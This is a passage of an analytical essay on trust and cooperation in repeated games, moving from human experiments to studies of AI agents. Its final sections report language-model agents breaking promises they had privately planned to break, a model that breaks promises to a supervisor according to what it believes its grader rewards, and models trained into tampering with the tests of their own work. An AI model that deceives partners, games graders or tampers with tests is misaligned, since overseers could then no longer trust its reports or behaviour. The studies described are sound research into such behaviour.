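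Raising δ from 0.6 to 0.8 doubled the expected length of a game from two and a half rounds to five. Cooperation rose from 18% to 40% in selfish groups, whose members had said they would betray a cooperator in a one-off game. But the gap between prosocial and selfish groups shrank only from 54 percentage points to 45, even though self-interested players can sustain full cooperation when δ is 0.8.

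### Whether the two findings conflict

Dreber and colleagues found that generosity mattered little when self-interest could support cooperation, while Kölle and colleagues found that it mattered a lot. Both can be right, because a self-interested player's best choice depends on what his partners are likely to do, and this varied much more between groups in Kölle and colleagues' study than in Dreber and colleagues'.

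The table shows the minimum probability a self-interested player must assign to the partner playing tit-for-tat, rather than always defecting, for tit-for-tat to be the better choice. The figures for Dreber and colleagues' games allow for the reversed moves. The last column shows how many people cooperated in the first round.

| Game | Chance needed | Cooperated in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues, ratio 1.5 | No chance is enough | 54% |
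| Dreber and colleagues, ratio 2 | 52% | 75–79% |
| Dreber and colleagues, ratio 2.5 | 35% | 75–79% |
| Dreber and colleagues, ratio 4 | 17% | 75–79% |
| Kölle and colleagues, δ = 0.8, prosocial groups | 50% | 85% |
| Kölle and colleagues, δ = 0.8, mixed groups | 50% | 67% |
| Kölle and colleagues, δ = 0.8, selfish groups | 50% | 40% |

At ratios of 2 and above, enough people cooperated that a self-interested player would gain by cooperating too. Too few did in the selfish groups, where only 26% of members cooperated in the first game and an average of 37% did over the last ten. A self-interested member who judged his partners correctly would therefore have defected, but he would have had good reason to cooperate in a mixed group with the same payoffs and δ. A prosocial player with an inner penalty of €10 needs only a 33% chance that his partner will cooperate at this δ, so he could reasonably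 have cooperated in any of the three groups.

The claim that the two agents behave alike in a long relationship assumes that they face similar partners and expect similar things of them. This was roughly true in Dreber and colleagues' study, because generous and ungenerous participants drew their partners from the same pool. In Kölle and colleagues' study, the prosocial and selfish groups did not share a pool of partners, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of the players' own motives and their partners' behaviour.

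This shows that the findings are compatible, but it doesn't show that motives made no difference among people with the same partners. The mixed groups' average of 67% could mean that both kinds of member cooperated equally often, or that prosocial members cooperated 85% of the time, as they did among themselves, and selfish members about half the time. Comparing the two kinds of member within mixed groups at δ = 0.8 would test equivalence more directly than comparing whole groups. So would repeating the unannounced version at that δ and looking at the first round of the first game.

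### What a gift to a stranger measures

The two experiments also measured different things. In a dictator game, the recipient hasn't helped or trusted the giver, so a conditional cooperator has no kindness to return and a person who hates betraying others has nobody to betray. Either could keep the whole $6 and still be trust-preserving. Kölle and colleagues object that the dictator game doesn't measure the social preferences that matter when people respond to each other's choices.

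Dreber and colleagues defend using the dictator game to measure generosity by citing evidence that people who give more in it also give more to charity and are more likely to return money that reaches them in misaddressed envelopes. The researchers acknowledge that giving changes with details of the experiment, such as the range of choices available. In their own data, people who reported more helpful behaviour towards colleagues and others close to them were also more likely to give, but these reports did not predict how often people cooperated in the repeated games.

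A measure that only partly captures a motive makes that motive look less important than it is. For example, if 60% of givers and 40% of non-givers would return a partner's cooperation in a one-off game, and those people cooperated 35 percentage points more often in the long game than everyone else, givers would cooperate only 7 points more often than non-givers. Dreber and colleagues estimate a difference of 4 points for the higher ratios, with an interval from −6 to 14, which does not rule this out. Their result is good evidence that small gifts to strangers are a poor guide to who will cooperate when cooperation is in their own interest, but weaker evidence that conditional cooperators and self-interested people behave alike under those conditions.

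Kölle and colleagues' question is much closer to the choice people face in the repeated game, which makes it a better predictor but makes the prediction less surprising. People's answers also don't show why they chose to cooperate. Confusion seems an unlikely reason, because prosocial and selfish participants did about equally well on a short intelligence test. Kölle and colleagues also asked people to sort 50 balls into two containers. They told participants that the rule was to use the blue one, but each ball put in the yellow one earned an extra two cents. Prosocial participants put 23 balls in the blue container on average, and selfish ones put in 15. Some of what looks like concern for a partner may therefore be a general willingness to follow rules.

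The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Kölle and colleagues note that other researchers grouped people by personality traits associated with cooperation, such as agreeableness, and found only small effects on cooperation that soon disappeared.

### Whether long games change what people want

All of these comparisons treat generosity as something people bring to the game. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether the game itself can change it. They randomly assigned sessions, with 96 people in total, to one of two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the long version, the game continued with probability 7/8 after each round, and most people learned to cooperate. In the short version, it continued with probability 1/8, betrayal paid slightly more, and most people learned to defect. Everyone played about 50 rounds, and the researchers adjusted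 the starting money so that those who had cooperated did not end up richer.

The participants then played several one-off games with anonymous partners. In a dictator game, people who had played the long version gave away an average of 22.7% of their money, and those who had played the short version gave 9.5%. In a trust game, the long-version group returned 33.7% of the available money to a partner who had trusted them, and the short-version group returned 22.1%. Neither giving nor returning money could earn them anything later.

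People might have been kinder after the long games because they thought better of the other participants, who had been through the same experience. To test this, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the dictator game online with 237 Americans, whose recipients had not played the earlier games. People still gave more after the long version, 27.4% compared with 16.5%, so what they had learned about the recipients is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

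The length of the games may not have caused the difference, because the two versions also differed in the payoff from betrayal, the number of partners and, above all, how those partners behaved. The experiment also doesn't show whether the long games made people more generous or the short ones made them less so. It does show that the conditions that make cooperation profitable can affect how people treat someone they have nothing to gain from.

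If experience can do this, a person may begin a long relationship self-interested and end it partly trust-preserving, as Milchtaich and Weiss assumed. In their model the person changed toward an old partner, but here the change extended to strangers.

The effect may also have affected Dreber and colleagues' measure, because their participants played the dictator game last. People who had met cooperative partners might have given more. But Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in giving between their four ratios. They suggest this is because cooperation differed much less between their sessions (54% to 79% in the first round) than between Peysakhovich and Rand's two versions (roughly 15% and 85%).

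Experience also carries over to later repeated games. In *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Chang (2024) had people play two kinds of repeated game in succession. Those who started with games that supported cooperation later cooperated more in games where it was hard to sustain, and the effect lasted. This doesn't necessarily mean that they had become more generous, because they may have expected more cooperation from partners with the same experience. Peysakhovich and Rand's dictator games largely avoid this problem.

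Peysakhovich and Rand's results suggest that much of the change came from habit. Participants also answered three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The earlier games had a clear effect on people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but no significant effect on the 31 who got all three right. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that people carry over rules of thumb that worked in the earlier games, and that those who stop to think are more likely to notice that the situation has changed. By this account, someone who is honest out of habit may stay honest in a last round without thinking about it, but betray their partner once they work out what they would gain.

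## An agent that does not check what betrayal would pay

Someone who never works out what he could gain from a betrayal can't be tempted by the amount. If other people can see that he doesn't calculate, they may have good reason to trust him more than someone who calculates and then behaves equally well. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. We are impressed by one who agrees at once and suspicious of one who first asks how long it is.

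They study this with the envelope game. In each round, the agent receives an envelope that states what a betrayal would pay today. It may open the envelope or leave it closed, and then it either cooperates or betrays its partner. The partner sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If he stays, there is another round with probability δ. The numbers here are only an illustration:

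| | Agent gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | a = 3 | b = 3 |
| Agent betrays, small temptation (90% of rounds) | c₁ = 5 | d = −30 |
| Agent betrays, large temptation (10% of rounds) | c₂ = 50 | d = −30 |

The agent and its partner get nothing more once the relationship ends. In the model, betrayal hurts the partner so much that he would rather have no relationship than one with an agent that gives in to every large temptation. Here such an agent would give him an average of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 30 = −0.3 a round.

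### When the agent leaves the envelope closed

Suppose first that the partner leaves only after a betrayal. The agent then loses nothing by looking, so it has to be willing to cooperate even when it knows that the temptation is large. Lasting cooperation is worth a/(1 − δ), so the condition is

a/(1 − δ) ≥ c₂.

With these payoffs, δ must be at least 0.94. At δ = 0.95, the relationship is worth 60 to the agent, which still cooperates after reading that it would gain 50 from a betrayal.

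Now suppose that the partner also leaves if the agent looks. An agent that opens the envelope has already lost the relationship, so it may as well betray him whatever it finds. On average this pays 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5. With p as the chance of a small temptation, the agent leaves the envelope closed and cooperates if

a/(1 − δ) ≥ pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂,

which requires a δ of at least 0.68. At δ = 0.9, the relationship is worth 30. That is enough to keep the agent from looking, but not enough to keep it honest if it had looked and found 50. By staying ignorant, the agent makes the average temptation matter instead of the largest one.

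If δ is only 0.5, the relationship is worth 6 to the agent, but it can expect 9.5 from betraying its partner at once. It therefore betrays, and the partner leaves after the first round. This outcome is also an equilibrium at every higher δ, because an agent that expects its partner to leave anyway has no future relationship to lose by betraying. Hoffman and colleagues prove that these three are the only equilibria if the players neither randomise nor change their strategy from round to round.

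### What a partner learns from a look

The partner's threat to leave if the agent looks is credible, even though looking itself harms nobody. At δ = 0.9, an agent that has looked will betray its partner when the temptation is large, and a partner who stays with such an agent loses 0.3 a round. If there is even a small chance that the agent will look, the partner does better by paying attention to whether it does.

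A partner would learn much less from the agent's record of cooperation than from seeing whether it checks what it would gain by betrayal. An agent that checks, but betrays only when the gain is large, still has a 35% chance of getting through ten rounds without betraying anyone. If the partner started with even odds between this agent and one that never checks, ten honest rounds would leave him only 74% sure that he had the one that never checks. If he saw the agent check even once, he would know that he had the other.

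A partner needn't mind a calculating agent if the relationship is worth more to the agent than the largest temptation, as at δ = 0.95, or if betrayal does the partner little harm. If he lost 20 from a betrayal instead of 30, he would gain 0.7 a round even from an agent that gave in to every large temptation, so he would stay.

The agent that leaves the envelope closed at δ = 0.9 is still self-interested. It doesn't look because looking would end the relationship, and if it could look in secret, it would look and take the 50. A fixed-rule agent could read the same figure and still cooperate, and so could an agent with an inner penalty of more than 20 for betrayal. A partner who leaves after any look will therefore sometimes lose an honest agent that was only curious. To tell a self-interested agent from these two, an observer would have to let the agent believe it could look unseen, then watch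 what it did when the temptation was large.

In a variation of the game, looking also reveals how likely another round is. An agent that doesn't look can't behave differently in the last round, because it doesn't know which round that is. Hoffman and colleagues suggest this as a reason people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. People needn't work this out for themselves, since in the simulations strategies that earn more spread through learning or evolution, and the populations settle into the same three outcomes. A person may simply have learned to feel that looking is wrong. This feeling could stop him from looking even in private, and he would then behave differently from the self-interested agent in the model.

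### Watching people decide whether to look

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people could pay to help someone. In one, they chose whether to find out the exact cost first, and in the other, the researchers timed their decisions. Some participants knew that another person would see how they had decided and then choose how much money to entrust to them. In both experiments, these participants were more likely than the others to help without calculating. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers did prove more trustworthy.

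Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one result from the study with 1,826 participants, compared with 735 originally. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed.

Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the cost-checking experiment with 1,306 pairs of people. The first member of each pair learned that a player in an earlier trust game had kept everything his partner had entrusted to him. She had 10 pence and could give up some of it to compensate the victim. She knew this would cost between nothing and 10 pence and could check the exact amount before deciding. The two then played a trust game like Johnsen and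 Kvaløy's, in which the second member could entrust her with up to 10 pence.

| | Helper did not check the cost | Helper checked the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their money that observers entrusted | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| The same, for observers who understood the game best | 68.3% | 62.7% |
| Share that helpers returned | 48.7% | 43.5% |

The difference in what helpers returned is clear, but the difference in trust is less certain. It was not statistically significant across all observers, although a Bayesian analysis favoured it, and it was only just significant among those who understood the game best.

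Not checking is also a weak clue to what a particular person will do. If the shares that helpers returned roughly followed a bell curve, there would be only about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen helper who hadn't checked would return more than a randomly chosen helper who had checked.

Some people also skipped the check to impress an observer. When nobody could see, 78% of participants checked the cost, but only 69% did when the observer would find out. If being watched made nobody more likely to check, about three in ten of those who didn't check in public would have checked in private. That three in ten behaved like the self-interested agent in the envelope game.

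In a further experiment, participants could pay to punish the cheat instead of compensating the victim. They decided about 8% faster when observers would learn their decision time, but observers did not trust fast punishers more, and fast punishers did not return more. Making people decide quickly doesn't seem to make them more cooperative either. The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) on an earlier experiment with time pressure found results consistent with no causal effect. Speed could still be a sign of a cooperative character, since cooperative people might tend to decide quickly when nobody makes them.

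An earlier study raised doubts about whether people who look are more selfish. Capraro and Kuilder (2015), in *To know or not to know?*, asked people to choose between 20 cents each for themselves and a stranger, and 30 cents for themselves and 10 for the stranger. Some participants knew only that one option was fair and the other favoured themselves, and could ask to see the amounts. Those who looked were no more selfish than people who had been shown the amounts without asking. But observers' estimates of how many of those who looked would choose selfishly were 23 percentage points too high.

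Only about 10% of participants chose not to look, so the experiment provides little evidence about them. It is also a weak test of the envelope game, in which looking matters because the temptation is occasionally very large. In the experiment, the most anyone could gain by being selfish was 10 cents, and no one risked losing a relationship.

Capraro and Kuilder then asked other people how much they usually try to learn about the consequences before doing someone a favour. Those who said they tried to learn more gave less to a stranger, but their answers explained only about 3% of the variation in giving. About half of observers expected a person who looked to be less generous, but a quarter expected the person to be more generous. An agent that avoids looking in order to seem trustworthy will therefore deter some partners.

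### Self-interested reasons to become trustworthy

An agent that can be trusted not to calculate the gains from betrayal may do better than one that always chooses the action with the highest payoff. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued similarly against Hobbes's Foole. The Foole considers whether to break a covenant only after others have accepted him as a partner, whereas Gauthier asked what sort of person they would accept in the first place.

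Gauthier compared two dispositions. A "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever benefits her most given what others do, like the self-interested agent. A "constrained maximiser" is a conditional cooperator. She cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated, even when she could gain more by cheating them. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and refuse to cooperate with straightforward ones, so a self-interested person choosing between the two dispositions would choose to be a constrained maximiser. If nobody could see anyone else's disposition, straightforward maximisers would do better. Gauthier thought that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

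The economist Robert Frank made a related argument based on emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Someone who would feel guilty about cheating stays honest even when he is certain that nobody will find out. If the emotion shows in his face and voice in ways that are hard to fake, people will choose him for work in which they can't monitor him. He gives up some chances to cheat safely, but gains partners who would not otherwise have trusted him. Frank's honest person doesn't cheat because he would feel guilty, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximiser doesn't cheat because he reasons differently about what to do.

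Frank also thought that a good record is some evidence of a conscience. People tend to give too much weight to immediate rewards, so a person who is honest only out of prudence will often give in to temptation against his own long-run interest. A person with a conscience also feels guilt immediately, which helps him resist. This argument is close to Hume's remark about knaves. It applies only to self-interested agents that are impatient or make mistakes, unlike those in the models above.

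### How well others must be able to judge

Take the seller in the trust game, who gets 0.6 for honouring trust, 1 for betraying it and 0 if nobody trusts him. Suppose that he meets each buyer once, that his past conduct is unknown, and that buyers judge a seller's disposition correctly with probability A. If buyers trust only sellers who seem honest, an honest seller earns 0.6A on average, and a self-interested one earns 1 − A, since buyers trust him only by mistake. Honesty pays better if

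0.6A > 1 − A,

that is, if buyers are right more than 62.5% of the time. If betrayal always paid 10 instead of 1, they would have to be right more than 94% of the time.

Buyers must also have a reason to rely on their judgment. As before, they need at least an even chance that the seller will honour their trust. If they judge correctly 80% of the time and fewer than 20% of sellers are honest, even a seller who seems honest probably isn't, so nobody buys. If more than 80% are honest, buyers should trust even sellers who seem dishonest, and the self-interested seller then earns 1 every time while the honest one earns only 0.6. So the disposition is worth acquiring only while both kinds of seller are fairly common.

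Frank reached a similar conclusion with an example in which people can pay to find out whether a partner is a cooperator or a defector. Two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. Checking a partner costs 1, so a cooperator who checks and works only with other cooperators gets 3. A cooperator who doesn't check averages 4 times the share of cooperators in the population, which is also 3 when that share is 75%. Below 75%, cooperators check and earn more than defectors, so their share grows. Above 75%, they stop checking and defectors earn more, so the cooperators' share shrinks. The population therefore settles at 75% cooperators.

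In Gauthier's own calculation, both sides of a prisoner's dilemma judge each other. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, q the chance that a straightforward maximiser deceives and exploits a constrained one, and r the share of constrained maximisers. In all other meetings, both players defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained maximiser expects 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q, and a straightforward one expects 1 + 4rq. Constraint pays better if

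p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

| Share of constrained maximisers | p must exceed q by a factor of | Highest q allowed if p is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 39% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 32% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 12% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 1.6% |

If constrained maximisers are common, they do not need to judge others very accurately. But the first few in a population of straightforward maximisers would have to avoid almost every deception, because they would rarely meet anyone worth cooperating with.

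It is unclear whether strangers can judge this well. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (2024), raters spent one to eight seconds on each of 94 players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They did better than guessing, but expected 58.7% of the players to cooperate in the first round, when 74.5% did. People who know each other well may judge more accurately, but they also have more of each other's past behaviour to go on.

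### Pretending to have the disposition

A self-interested agent would do better still if it could seem honest without being honest. If buyers recognise an honest seller with probability A and trust a pretender with probability f, the honest seller earns more only if 0.6A is greater than f. When buyers recognise an honest seller 80% of the time, a pretender who deceives them more than 48% of the time earns more.

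Some signs of a cooperative character are easy to copy. In a televised prisoner's dilemma, contestants who started the laughter were more likely to cooperate, but *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (2012) points out that defectors can presumably laugh easily too. Frank argued that people will come to rely on signs that are difficult to fake or require a sacrifice to fake, such as expressions that few people can produce at will.

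People seem to discount signs of trustworthiness that could be fake. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had people divide money with someone before playing a trust game. Generosity won more trust if the giver hadn't known that a trust game would follow and couldn't lie about the gift. Ungenerous people who could lie about what they had given did so, and then proved untrustworthy.

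Frank's argument has another problem even if no one can fake emotions. Someone may love his partner today and stop tomorrow, so a sincere display now doesn't guarantee what he will do later. Hoffman and colleagues mention this criticism and say their model instead assumes that an agent can't check what he would gain by betrayal while appearing not to, which they consider more realistic. They think this is often true because someone who weighs the gain has to ask questions or takes longer to answer. The assumption is less plausible when he can work out the gain in his head or can't help knowing it, like the treasurer who receives the money from the sale of the club's building.

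### Keeping faith when the moment comes

Suppose a seller has acquired the disposition, and it has already earned him the buyer's trust. Betrayal would now give him a payoff of 1 instead of 0.6, and nobody would ever find out. Why should a rational person not betray the buyer?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though he then acts irrationally. In the same way, it might be rational to become trustworthy and still irrational to honour trust when betraying it would benefit you more.

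Gauthier rejected this separation and held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. He later proposed a narrower test in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), under which the agent must do better by keeping its word than if it had never given it. The seller passes because honouring trust gives him 0.6, and without his assurance he would have had nothing. Someone whose threat has failed usually doesn't pass, because carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it.

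Critics can reply that once the buyer has paid, it is no longer relevant how the seller would have fared had he never given his word. The dispute is over whether to judge each act separately or as part of a plan, and no record of behaviour can settle it. But the agent's own view matters, because a seller who agrees with Parfit and can still reconsider will betray the buyer, and buyers who know this won't trust him. Frank largely avoids the problem, because the honest person he describes would feel worse after cheating and so has no wish to cheat, at least if the gain is small enough.

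### A self-interested agent that has changed itself

If the change is complete, the agent is now trust-preserving, whatever its reasons for changing. Within the limits of its new disposition, it will not betray trust in the last round or when nobody is watching, so neither situation will reveal that it was once self-interested.

Why the seller acquired a conscience may still matter if he can lose it. Suppose he moves to a market where buyers can't judge character at all and trust half of all sellers at random. Honesty now earns him 0.3 on average and betrayal 0.5. If he values honesty only for the trade it brings and can get rid of his conscience, he has reason to, whereas a seller who values trust for its own sake would want to keep it. An observer might not see the difference for some time, because a conscience that took years to acquire may not disappear quickly.

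A self-interested agent designing its own conscience would also leave out any restraint that didn't pay. Suppose an honest seller earns 0.6 each time a buyer trusts him, while betrayal would pay 10 in one encounter out of a hundred and 1 in the others. A seller whose conscience allows betrayal only when it pays 10 earns an average of about 0.69. Buyers who gain 1 when the seller is honest would still trust him, even if they knew about the exception, unless the rare betrayal cost them more than 99. If it did, the seller would have to give up the exception or hide it.

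## Tests on AI agents whose motives or beliefs can be set

Experimenters can train a language model to act on a stated motive and then check whether observers notice. This comes close to giving an agent a conscience, which they cannot do with a person. They can also change what an AI agent believes about who is judging it, or prevent it from remembering earlier occasions.

### Training in a motive

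In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) made two agents from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. They trained one to maximise its own expected points, and the other to give equal weight to that goal and to the points it would get if the other player used the same strategy. They call this second motive Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

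Each agent learned from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each example contained a set of payoffs, step-by-step reasoning and the best strategy for the agent's motive. Lu and colleagues then had the agents play several one-off games, each with six sets of payoffs. The agents had no memory of earlier games, and they stated what they would do in either role. The last column of the table comes from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

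| | Self-interested agent | Kantian agent | GPT-4o without this training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates as first mover | 100% | 98% | 97% | 30% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation as second mover | 0% | 89% | 98% | 31% |
| Trust game: trusts the other player | 100% | 99% | 97% | 44% |
| Trust game: honours trust | 55% | 88% | 95% | 33% |

The two trained agents behaved almost identically as first movers but nearly oppositely as second movers. The second move is the better test of motive for the same reason as Reuben and Suetens's question about the last round. Because the agents played the same games and differed only in their training, the difference in their second moves comes from the motive.

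The self-interested agent made a mistake by cooperating in its first moves. It predicted that its partners would return cooperation only about half the time. With payoffs of 90 for betrayal, 45 for mutual cooperation, 15 for mutual defection and 10 for being betrayed, cooperating would then earn about 28 points on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that too many of the agent's training examples were cases in which cooperating first was the best choice.

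The Kantian agent is closest to a conditional cooperator, since it cooperated only 6% of the time after a defection. But its motive doesn't always favour returning cooperation. With the payoffs just given, two players who both cooperate when they move first and defect when they move second average 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. The agent returned cooperation only 32% of the time with those payoffs, but every time with the other five sets.

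A self-interested player should never honour trust in a one-off trust game, but the agent trained to be self-interested did so more often than people do. It even honoured trust more often when betrayal earned 90 points (77% of the time) than when it earned 80 (33%). The motive it had learned in one game carried over badly to another, so anyone testing an agent with a trained-in motive has to check that the agent really has that motive.

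Lu and colleagues also had the agents act as two rival firms setting prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could see up to 100 rounds of past prices and profits. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 1.93. One set of instructions stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

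| | Instructions stress long-run profit | Instructions mention undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two Kantian agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o without this training | 1.84 | 1.53 |

New instructions changed the trained agents' prices by 0.20 to 0.25, while the difference between the two motives was never more than 0.09. Under the long-run instructions, a Kantian agent charged slightly more than the self-interested agent it played against (1.68 against 1.66), which reverses the order in the table. There were only three runs of each kind, so these prices mostly show how the agents responded to their instructions. It is also unclear what a trust-preserving firm should do here, because keeping the rival's trust means overcharging customers.

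### Comparing private plans with public promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had AI agents write down a private plan before every promise, to try to distinguish promises the agents had planned to break from those they broke after changing their minds. They used GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, in groups of five that played ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote their plans, announced in turn what they would do, and acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

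The agents played six games. In one, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. If all order cheap dishes, each gets a payoff of 3, and if all order expensive ones, each gets 2. A single diner who orders the expensive dish gets 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8, so the game is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. In the other five games, the agents contributed to a shared fund, fished from a lake that could collapse, chose whether to volunteer for a task that only one of them had to do, decided whether to visit a bar that was fun only when uncrowded, or worked on a project that was only as good as the weakest contribution.

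The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Shared fund | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Volunteering | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Weakest contribution | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Agents had nearly always planned to break their word in the games where they broke it most often. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 and Llama had privately planned to break over 99% of the announcements they went on to break. But in the volunteering game, the figure for GPT-5.2 was under 5%.

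Agents sometimes broke their announcements in ways that helped the group. Llama announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, and its groups earned 2.99 on average. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, so everyone ended up with 2. Agents also sometimes kept their announcements without cooperating. In the shared-fund game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and few by the last. Judging by their payoffs, Claude's average contribution rose from nothing to about two of its five tokens, while GPT-5.2 was openly contributing almost nothing by the end.

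Mixed groups produced clearer cases of exploitation. In a restaurant game, a single Llama agent that announced first earned an average of 0.02 a round when playing with four Claude agents, while they earned 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama tended to order a cheap dish when the others announced one, as if their announcements were binding, while the others ordered expensive dishes whatever Llama announced. However, when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more.

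The experiment provides little evidence about the models' own motives. The rules of every game included an instruction to maximise payout, so an obedient model and a self-interested one would have had the same reason to lie. Each model's honesty also varied enormously from game to game, which suggests that it depended largely on the setting. If the private plans are genuine, they show that many broken promises weren't last-minute changes of mind. Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is itself text the model generates and may not reflect how it reaches a decision.

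### Changing what the agent believes its judge wants

Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that an automated grader scores highly. A model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do what its developers want behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives by making models believe that the grader rewarded different behavior from what the developers wanted.

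Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one way of writing code and users who preferred another. For the second copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the difference in their style showed whose preference the model followed. The documents had to describe both preferences, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too.

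To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think that model's training was too weak, but the method may also be somewhat biased towards the grader.

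They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preferences over those of users or leadership more than earlier ones did. When a conflict did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less over the run.

Another experiment tested promise-keeping instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could complete its task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts in each case.

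| | Believes the grader wants the task done and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader wants honesty and leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

An agent with a fixed rule of keeping promises would score zero in both columns, and one that served the company's leadership would break more promises in the second column than in the first. The late version did what it believed the grader wanted. It kept 91% of its promises in the second situation, so someone who saw it only there might have thought it trustworthy. The early version's behavior depended less on what it believed the grader wanted, but it wasn't trust-preserving either, since it broke at least 24% of its promises whatever it believed.

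Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to revealing a motive. The task was the same in both columns and only the model's beliefs differed, so the gap shows that its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. It does not show why the model valued the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and that their measure does not distinguish between the two. The documents may also have had side effects. In the early version, they reduced promise-breaking regardless of which side they described as wanting honesty, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

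The method also distinguished models that had learned to cheat from the original versions. Redwood Research had trained versions of two models on programming tasks in a way that led them to tamper with the tests of their own work. The trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned tampering, so the training seems to have produced a broader tendency to please the grader.

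The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model. A finding of no effect in a new model is also hard to interpret, because the model may be indifferent to the grader or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

### Watching a simulation before acting

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, ask what happens if two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma before playing it themselves, only once. After watching a single simulation, the agents know that they are the real ones and that nothing they do can influence anyone later, so they defect.

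The result changes if simulations can be nested, so that simulated agents may have watched a simulation themselves. Suppose each level has a 90% chance of having another simulation below it. The innermost pair acts first, the next pair sees what they did and acts, and so on up to the real pair, whose choices alone determine the payoffs. An agent about to act knows how many simulations it has seen, but not whether anyone is watching it.

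Suppose both agents play grim trigger and have seen only cooperation so far. Each agent has a 10% chance of being real, in which case defecting earns it 5 instead of 3. It has a 90% chance of being in a simulation, in which case the pairs above it will see the defection and defect too, so the real payoff will be 1 instead of 3. Defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average, and cooperating is worth 3. If the chance of each further simulation is p, defecting is worth 5 − 4p, so cooperating is better when p is above 0.5.

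This is the same threshold as in the endless game between two partners, with p in place of δ. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds in general. The chance that the real choice comes after exactly k simulations is (1 − p)p^k, which is also the weight of round k in a repeated game with discount factor p. The folk theorem therefore applies here too, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

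Cooperation in this game results only from the setting. When p is high enough, an agent that cares only about its own real payoff cooperates, just as an agent that always cooperates would. The proof assumes that agents can't tell a simulation from reality and care only about what happens in reality.

### Trials that the agent cannot remember

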